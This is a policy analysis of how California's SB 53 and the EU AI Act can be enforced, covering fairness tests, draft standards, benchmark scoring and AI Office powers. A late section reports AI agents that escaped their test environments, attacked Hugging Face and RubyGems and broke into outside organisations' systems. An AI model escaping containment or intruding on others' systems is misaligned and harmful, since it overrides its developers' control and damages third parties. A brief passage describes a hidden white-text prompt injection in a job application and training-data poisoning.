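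Companies have an incentive to promise little, because a promise to "consider" outside testing is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to outside testing of every model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirements as low, since a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. An authority might then have to determine whether the company changed its rules before or after releasing a model that the old rules would have held back.

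The argument for this arrangement is that regulators don't yet know enough to write better rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and acting too late could leave society exposed, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step. They add that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a good reason to start with record-keeping, provided the records contain useful information.

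### False statements, whistleblowers and outside audits

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban makes vague documents riskier to publish, because somebody can check a company's claim that its testing is rigorous. It does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover for giving national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

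An authority often needs information from an employee to prove that a company's statement is false. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

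These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who notices a false safety report while working on something else may fall outside it, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

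An outside auditor could check a company's claims without waiting for an employee to come forward. SB 53 does not require audits. A company must describe how it uses third parties and summarize how far they were involved with each model, but it could lawfully report that they were not involved at all. Requiring audits would improve enforcement of promises that an auditor can check against records, such as promises about who approves a release. An auditor checking a claim that a model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous would, like the authority, have no agreed test to apply.

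### Evidence that disclosure changes safety

The best evidence comes from older industries. Since 2010, American law has required mine owners registered with the financial regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so researchers could isolate the effect of making them more prominent. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. The requirement reduced safety citations by 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and labour productivity by about 0.9 percent. Because government inspectors issue the citations, the fall in citations makes it less likely that mines were just under-reporting injuries.

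Publicity can also affect companies that have not been caught. From 2009 the American workplace safety agency issued press releases about penalties above a certain amount. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) compared the effects of penalties just above the cut-off with those of similar penalties just below it. After a press release, other workplaces nearby complied better and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much.

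Disclosure can also do harm. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly patients to study what happened after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery. It found that hospitals and surgeons became more selective about whom they operated on, and that health outcomes became worse overall, particularly for sicker patients. An AI company under similar pressure might avoid the tests most likely to produce embarrassing results.

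All three cases involved figures that outsiders could compare, such as citations, penalties and deaths. AI frameworks contain few comparable figures, and the incident reports in California and New York are confidential. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the reports without naming the companies, so the public will not know which developer to press for improvements. The American studies therefore support publishing frameworks and test results more strongly than confidential reporting, whose benefits depend on what the state does with the information.

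SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and researchers will have trouble measuring its effect even later. No earlier law required developers to count the incidents it covers in the same way, so researchers have no reliable baseline. Developers just under the $500 million revenue threshold could serve as a comparison group, but few companies of any size train models large enough for the law to cover.

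## Accuracy, robustness, bias and risk: duties that need an agreed method

Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the AI Act set quality requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the system's risks to an acceptable level. Article 10 requires suitable data and a search for bias, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

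An authority normally needs a test method to prove a breach. The Act leaves nearly all the details of that method open, so a provider can dispute the metric, the sample of applications, the test conditions (for instance, whether a recruiter reviews the results) and the pass mark.

### A hiring tool that passes one fairness test and fails two

Suppose a tool sorts job applications from two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 500 people are qualified, and in the second, 200 are. In both groups, the tool selects 80 percent of the qualified people and 20 percent of the unqualified people.

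| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 | 160 |
| All applicants selected | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

The tool passes a test of equal error rates. In either group, a qualified applicant has a 20 percent chance of rejection and an unqualified one has a 20 percent chance of selection. But the tool fails a test of equal selection rates, because it selects 50 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second. It also fails a test of whether selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, since 80 percent of those selected from the first group are qualified, compared with only 50 percent from the second. A recruiter who notices this may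 start to distrust the tool's selections from the second group, including the 160 people who are qualified.

These gaps follow from arithmetic. Let *b* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it selects. The selection rate is *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*), which here is 0.2 + 0.6*b*, so it is higher for the group with the larger share of qualified people. The share of selected people who are qualified is *tb* divided by the selection rate, and it also rises with *b*. If two groups have different shares of qualified people, only a tool that selects nobody can pass all three tests.

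The provider can therefore improve one result only by worsening another. It could make the tool stricter for the second group, so that it selected only 5 percent of the unqualified people. The tool would then select 160 qualified and 40 unqualified people, so 80 percent of those selected would be qualified, as in the first group. But the second group's selection rate would fall from 32 to 20 percent. If the provider instead raised that rate to 50 percent, the tool would select 500 people from a group with only 200 qualified members, so at most 40 percent of those selected could be qualified.

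All of these figures depend on who decided which applicants were qualified. Suppose that managers supplied the ratings and overlooked 100 qualified people in the second group. If the tool selects 20 percent of everyone the managers rated unqualified, including those 100, it selects 180 of the group's 300 actually qualified people, or 60 percent, and so also fails the test of equal error rates.

The small sample also adds uncertainty. Even with perfect ratings, a test of 500 qualified people in one group and 200 in the other could produce identical results for both when the real difference is six or seven percentage points, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

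Article 10 narrows the choice of test a little, because it refers to biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law. That prohibition covers neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are objectively justified. An authority would probably start with the selection rates of 50 and 32 percent, and the provider would respond by pointing to the difference in qualifications. EU law sets no general percentage at which such a gap is unlawful. American federal agencies chose one in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of an adverse effect. The second group's rate is 64 percent of the first group's, so the tool would fail that test. An employer could still defend its selection method, but the dispute would start from an agreed figure.

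### Data quality and bias

Article 10 requires the data for training and testing a system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. To apply this requirement, an authority has to decide whom the data should represent. Suppose women made up 10 percent of a company's past applicants but 45 percent of the people qualified for the job. A dataset with 10 percent women would represent the past applicants well but would include too few women to represent the qualified people. The Act refers to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which suggests that the data should represent future applicants, but nobody has data on them yet.

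CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee is writing two standards for this article. One of them, EN 18284, covers datasets. According to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it defines metrics and a methodology for assessing whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct. That should settle, for example, how to calculate the share of wrong entries in a dataset, even if it doesn't set a limit on that share.

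EN 18283 covers bias, and its drafters had trouble choosing a metric. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines both drafts as they stood in June 2025. Davenport, who leads the working group that writes them, marked the clause on measures of bias "help welcomed". The group had little finished work to draw on. *Standardised bias?* points out that ISO/IEC TS 12791, an existing international document on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, is a technical specification and not a full standard.

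The bias draft has since progressed, and the German edition is dated November 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project, describes the draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. This helps enforcement when a company has specified, for example, that selection rates must not differ by more than five points, because an authority can hold it to that figure. It would be a poor test on its own, since a company might not mind a bias that the law forbids. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, so the company's wishes are unlikely to be the only measure.

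Measuring bias also requires sensitive data. Filling in the table for two ethnic groups requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original Article 10(5) let providers use such data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Davenport explained that the committee was not standardising this paragraph, partly because it permits something rather than requiring it, and partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". A provider may therefore tell an authority that it was afraid to collect the data it needed. The authority can at least check whether the provider looked for another way to measure bias and recorded why that failed.

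### Acceptable remaining risk

Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 140 of the 700 qualified applicants. If the provider added a step in which a recruiter read the rejected applications and reinstated half of those people, the other 70, or 10 percent of all qualified applicants, would still be wrongly rejected.

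Whether a 10 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on the comparison. It is better than the 30 percent that recruiters miss when they work alone, but worse than the 5 percent that a competing tool misses. The people who bear the risk might also judge it differently from the company that sells the tool.

The draft standard for Article 9, EN 18228, leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider has to set criteria for each remaining risk and for all of them together, write a test plan, and keep the results in a risk management file. The draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which suits injuries better than discrimination because there is no common scale for the severity of an unfair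 rejection. An annex discusses how to set criteria for fundamental rights, but only as guidance.

An authority can hold the provider to the limit the provider set for itself, as with the meat processors' temperature limits. If the provider's file allows the tool and the recruiter together to miss at most 8 percent of qualified applicants, a test showing that they miss 10 percent proves a breach. If the file allows 15 percent, the same result is within the limit, and the authority must show that the limit was too lenient.

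The draft gives an authority one argument for doing so. The provider has to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft defines as accepted good practice, as distinct from research that is still experimental. If most comparable tools miss about 5 percent, the provider needs a good explanation for a limit of 15 percent. But the authority would first have to establish how comparable tools perform on the same metric with similar applicants.

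### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

In everyday language, accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. By that measure, the hiring tool is 80 percent accurate in both groups. A tool that rejected every applicant in the second group would also be 80 percent accurate for that group, because 800 of its 1,000 applicants are unqualified. A provider could therefore report a respectable accuracy figure for a tool that is useless to everyone in the group.

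Other metrics avoid this problem, but each prioritises a particular kind of error. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A shop may prefer a detector that catches most thieves but raises some false alarms, although the customers it wrongly flags might disagree. Using a single metric for both systems would suit one of them badly.

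The accuracy standard is also one of the later ones. Accuracy and robustness were originally going to share a document, EN 18229-2, and a robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still refers to it under that title. By July 2026 the number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to the list of drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the start of the German project for a separate accuracy standard, EN 18229-4, to 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness, EN 18229-5. The drafters can presumably reuse earlier text, but the drafts on risk and cybersecurity had reached the enquiry stage months before these projects began.

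EN 18229-4 will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu. Draft EN 18281 is more specific and describes methods for evaluating computer vision systems, according to its CEN entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These methods could help a company whose software reads X-ray images. For a hiring tool, the closest match on the Luxembourg list is ISO/IEC 4213, an international standard under development on measuring how well AI classifies and recommends.

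Robustness is harder to define than accuracy, because a tester has to decide what should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand. Tamponi and colleagues call these questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". An existing technical report on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no laboratory can test. For a hiring tool, the disturbances might include spelling mistakes, an unusual file format or a CV translated from Polish. If a spelling mistake moves an applicant from 12th to 14th, the provider can say that the ranking barely changed, but she loses her chance of an interview if only the top 12 get one.

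Cybersecurity also has to account for deliberate attacks. An applicant might hide an instruction to rank the application first, in white text on a white page. Article 15 also covers attackers who corrupt the training data or extract confidential information from a model. The result of a security test depends heavily on what the tester assumes about the attacker, because someone with a copy of the model can practise an attack thousands of times, while an ordinary applicant gets one try.

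CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard EN 18282, has clauses on these assumptions, acceptance criteria and several types of test. It is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. An authority can easily see that a justification is missing, but it needs expertise and probably a test to decide that one is wrong.

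### Procedures instead of pass marks

| Duty | Choices the Act leaves open | Draft standard | What the draft supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable remaining risk (Article 9) | How much harm is acceptable, and compared with what | EN 18228 | A process for setting criteria, but no acceptable levels |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Whom the data should represent, and how many errors are too many | EN 18284 | Metrics and a methodology |
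| Bias (Article 10) | Which groups, which fairness test and how large a gap | EN 18283 | Concepts, measures and requirements |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Which errors count, and how many are acceptable | EN 18229-4; EN 18281 for computer vision | General requirements and guidance; evaluation methods |
| Robustness (Article 15) | What must stay stable, and under which disturbances | EN 18229-5 | A separate project since August 2026 |
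| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Which attacks, by how capable an attacker | EN 18282 | Measures, tests and criteria for judging them |

Only the risk draft explicitly rules out fixed levels, but no other draft's published scope includes a numerical pass mark. The cybersecurity draft comes closest with its acceptance criteria. An authority should therefore expect the finished standards to describe how a careful provider chooses and runs a test, and much less often to specify what score is good enough.

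*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, says it might be impossible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says the standards should instead ensure that each provider's own choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". It also warns against requirements that are too abstract or open, and calls for standards to set out precise methods whose results others can verify.

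It makes sense for the committee to avoid pass marks, because the same standard has to work for exam grading, credit scoring and border control, where errors differ in kind and in how much harm they do. A pass mark that is strict for one use would be lax for another, and companies might stop improving their systems once they reached it.

But a standard without pass marks leaves an authority with much of its original problem. Suppose the Commission has cited EN 18228 in the Official Journal, and a provider follows the standard faithfully but sets a lenient limit. The provider then has the presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers, so the authority has to show that the limit is unacceptable even though the provider followed the approved process to set it.

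Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise in which general standards would set shared principles and terms, while standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A shared collection of methods and benchmarks would be easier to update than the standards. A standard for hiring software could specify who counts as qualified, how many applications to test and which gaps between groups to report. Even without a pass mark, this would narrow the dispute to whether the measured gap is too large. But writing standards for each field would take a lot of work. Each new field would need its own experts, and the committee is already late with the general standards.

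### How much the method can change the result

Research on AI tests shows that these choices can matter as much as the system being tested. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. Eighteen models from leading AI companies answered every question six times.

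The same six answers can produce very different scores, depending on the scoring method. Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times. Its score for a single try is 83 percent. If four of the six answers are drawn at random, the chance that at least one is right is 100 percent, and the chance that all four are right is 33 percent, because only 5 of the 15 possible draws leave out the wrong answer.

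The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try, and all five got at least one answer right in every family. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8 percent, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. If a law required these models to be 95 percent accurate, all five would pass on the single-try measure but fail on the strictest one. For weaker models, the gap between the most generous measure and the strictest was as large as 80 percentage points.

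Requiring sixteen correct answers in a row is demanding and doesn't suit every product. A single-try score better describes a hiring tool that reads each application once. Consistency matters more for software that handles the same kind of case all day with nobody checking it.

The results also show why an authority can't calculate one measure from another. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers right in a row only 61 percent of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. A hiring tool whose errors cluster could work well for most applicants but fail almost every time for those with, say, foreign diplomas. Neither an average nor a sample with few such applicants would reveal this.

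Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had failed, so the scores should be lower than on a random set of easy questions. They then dropped 64 of 315 families because too few people could solve the first question, and another 115, nearly half of the remainder, because an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. An authority that writes a test quickly for a single case should expect the provider's experts to look for the same faults.

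A well-made test can still measure the wrong thing. "Construct validity" is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how the makers of language model benchmarks address it. They warn that a high score on a test with low validity may be "irrelevant or even misleading", and they provide a checklist for designing better benchmarks. If a hiring tool predicts interviewers' ratings and its provider claims "95 percent accuracy at identifying qualified candidates", an authority should ask for evidence that the ratings predict performance at work.

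This research covers general language models, and few high-risk systems have had comparable scrutiny. A tool with a narrow task may be easier to test than a model that answers any question, but fewer outsiders test it.

### What an authority could prove without an agreed method

Once the duties apply, the simplest case is a provider that has not tested its system. Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on sale, against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. A provider that can't produce any results can't defend itself by disputing the method. If it has results, the dates on its files may show that it chose the threshold after seeing them. Regulators can enforce Article 10 in the same way when a provider never looked for bias or can't say where its training data came from.

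Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metric it used, in the instructions for use. An authority can then test the system against a measure that the provider chose. Suppose the provider declares that the hiring tool finds 80 percent of qualified applicants. The authority takes 400 applications that the provider itself rated as qualified and runs them through the current version, which selects 260, or 65 percent. If the declared figure were right, the tool would select about 320, and chance alone would rarely bring the number below 300.

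The provider's own ratings avoid a problem with ordinary company records. An employer learns how well people work only after hiring them, so its records can't identify qualified applicants whom the tool rejected. If the provider has no usable ratings, the authority could ask several recruiters to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's decisions. This is slower, and the provider could dispute the recruiters' judgment.

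The provider might also reply that its 80 percent figure applied to engineers and that the authority tested applications from nurses. This is a good answer if the instructions limit the tool to engineering jobs, but not if they recommend it for every profession. A more serious weakness is that a provider can declare a low figure or pick a flattering metric. Customers may respond to a low figure by buying another product, but they can't easily tell when a metric is flattering, and the rejected applicants don't choose the product.

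An authority can also act when a system fails by every reasonable method. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with 500 qualified people. It selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from the first group, and 50 qualified and 100 unqualified people from the second. It therefore selects 50 percent of the first group but only 15 percent of the second, and it misses 20 percent of the qualified people in the first group but 90 percent in the second. Of the people it selects, 80 percent are qualified in the first group but only a third in the second. The tool fails whichever of the three fairness tests the provider chooses. Similarly, if a tool is meant for all applicants but its training data includes no women, the data would fail any measure of representativeness.

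Some tests for bias don't require deciding who is qualified. An authority could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, with one name typical of each group. If the tool scores the first group's name higher in 600 pairs and the second group's name higher in 400, neither chance nor a difference in qualifications could plausibly explain the gap. The provider would have to explain why a name affects the score. But finding no difference would prove little, since a tool that ignores names may still mark applicants down for career breaks, which are more common among women.

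An authority could not use any of these approaches against the first hiring tool, with selection rates of 50 and 32 percent, if its provider tested it, kept the records and declared its performance correctly. The tool may still be unlawful, but to prove that, the authority would have to choose one of the fairness tests, defend the choice against two others that are also reasonable, and justify a limit that no draft standard is likely to supply.

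## The most capable general-purpose models: enforcement under a code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate each model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The article requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard. Companies and the AI Office use a voluntary code of practice instead.

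The European Commission lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### A measurable trigger for a duty that is hard to measure

In any Article 55 case, the AI Office first has to show that the model belongs to the systemic-risk category. This is fairly easy because the Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

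Engineers can estimate the number of calculations used to train a model in two ways. For a typical language model, they multiply the number of parameters (the values the model learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. They can also multiply the number of chips by the calculations each chip performs per second and by the training time in seconds. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, they reach the same total in about 35 days. The AI Office can therefore check a company's figure against its computing bills.

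The regulator and the developer may still disagree about which calculations count toward the threshold, for example those that produced synthetic training data. This matters only for models near the threshold, and the largest models exceed it by a wide margin. The EPA and Hoechst Celanese had the same kind of dispute over benzene.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A small model trained on specialised biological data could be riskier than a large one that mostly translates. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and lets the Commission add a smaller model with similar capabilities. Both routes again require someone to measure capabilities. For most models, the threshold still makes it easy to decide who has to carry out an evaluation, but it doesn't help in judging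 whether the evaluation was any good.

### What the code of practice contains

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is for companies with duties under Article 55.

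A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework, sets levels of risk, tests its models against them and sends the AI Office a report on each model. It might define one level as the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, and promise not to release a model at that level without certain safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that their commitments include reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

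Much of this resembles SB 53, but the code goes further on outside testing. It generally calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

### What signing gives a company

Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55 lets a provider rely on the code to show compliance. The Commission assessed the code as adequate in August 2025, so a signatory has a checklist that its regulator has already accepted. The Commission must also take code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

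A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies. The code is likely to influence how the AI Office judges that company too. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers either to have signed or to comply with the code's three chapters by other means.

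Signing the code gives a provider no presumption of conformity, because under the Act only harmonised standards and common specifications create one. Suppose a harmonised standard required testers to spend 40 hours trying to make a model attack a computer network. A provider that did so would be presumed to comply, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise. If the provider had only signed the code, the Commission could find the same 40 hours inadequate without rebutting a presumption.

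The Commission would still struggle to fine a company for doing exactly what the code describes. EU courts protect expectations that an authority creates by giving precise assurances, and the Commission has called the code adequate. But many of the code's commitments are open-ended, so a company can seldom point to a precise step that the Commission approved.

If a company breaches the code, the Commission would still have to show that the company's evaluation or risk reduction fell short of Article 55. The breach would be evidence of that, but it would not automatically be a breach of the law, unlike a broken promise under SB 53.

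### The AI Office's powers

| Power | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | A legal basis and a stated purpose |
| Evaluate a model, itself or through outside experts | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Demand measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Grounds for considering this necessary and appropriate |
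| Impose a fine | A breach that was intentional or negligent |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, far more than California's law allows.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission uses these powers. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand the source code, the weights and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can ask for as much access as the company gives its own employees, and more. It can also make the company switch off logs that would trace the evaluators' work, because a company could otherwise learn the test questions and train its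 next model to pass them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, but has to consider whether they have worked for an AI provider in the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but can make qualified experts harder to find, since people who know how to test these models often learned by working for the companies that make them.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can then see the file. In an urgent case with a risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of about ten years.

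The AI Office needs specialists to use these powers. It had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The figures may differ because they come from different dates or were counted differently. The Office can also draw on a lead scientific adviser and on the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise it on subjects such as evaluation methods.

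### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. More than 30 companies received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. Forty safety specialists are therefore little more than one per company, although only some of these companies make models with systemic risk.

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

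The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data, a breach that is easy to prove. The answers on security will be much harder to use, because a company can describe its precautions at length and the AI Office must still decide whether they were good enough.

### The agents that left their tests

The security questions became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into the systems of three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

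*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

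### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore very clearly does not apply to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape puts it into service.

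The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

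The narrower version fits the Act's wording badly, although it appeals to common sense. Under the Act, a company makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of business. An agent that breaks into somebody's server has an effect there, but nobody has supplied the agent.

The Commission has better arguments. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's network is no longer in a simulation. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately, to gather data on how a system performs its intended task. The recitals also call for evaluation before a model's first release and risk reduction throughout its life, which would make little sense if the duties began only on release. A company can answer that it must have done this work by the time it releases a model,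 and that it has no duties for a model it never releases. The Commission's new rules on interim measures may support its reading, since they let it keep a model off the market, but an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act.

Soares found no consensus among legal experts. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the stronger case for a model they never release. Their case is weaker for a model they release later, because the Commission can then ask what they did about warning signs from the tests. It is weakest for a model that was already on sale when they tested it, because the exemption covers only what happens before release.

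The Commission can avoid part of the dispute by investigating the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in the EU. If the same staff, monitoring and containment protect both experimental and released models, a failure to protect one group is evidence about how well the other is protected.

In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. If the Act required a report about a test, at least one duty under Article 55 must apply to models in testing once they interact with outside systems.

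A broad reading also gives companies a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, or to look less closely at the results, because they may fear being fined for what they find. But if the law covers only released models, a company could run its most capable model internally for a year with no duty to contain it, even though that model could still attack other companies' servers.

### When the breach happened

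Article 55 already applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August. A company could also argue that it cannot be fined for a breach that ended before then, because the EU Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the breach.

The Commission could reply that the breach was the poor risk assessment, which continued until the company corrected it, possibly well into August or later. The Commission's rules on time limits cover continuing breaches. The Commission would then need dated records of when the company changed its tests and its containment, which may be one reason for its questions in November.

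### What a fine would require

The simplest case is a missing evaluation. If the AI Office asks a provider for its tests of a model released in September and the provider has none, the reply proves the breach. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. None of these cases depends on a technical standard, and the first fine may well be for a case like these.

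An inadequate evaluation is much harder to prove. Suppose a provider tests whether its model can break into computer networks by giving it one hour on each of 50 practice networks, and the model breaks into five. The AI Office repeats the test with ten hours per network and better tools, and the model breaks into 30. The provider's test understated what the model could do, but to prove a breach, the Commission has to show that the state of the art when the provider ran its test called for more time or better tools.

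The Commission could point to what other developers did that month, to published research or to the provider's own tests of earlier models. The provider could answer that the better tools came out after its test, or that spending ten hours on each network would have delayed the release for little benefit. If three of five competitors also stopped after an hour, the Commission would have a difficult case.

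The outcome of an enforcement case could depend on what "state of the art" means. The code's glossary places the state of the art at the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The draft risk management standard for high-risk systems uses the same phrase for accepted good practice. A provider whose testing is as good as every competitor's would meet the second definition but might not meet the first. Article 55 uses the phrase without defining it, and the code does not bind a court, so a judge would have to choose between the two definitions.

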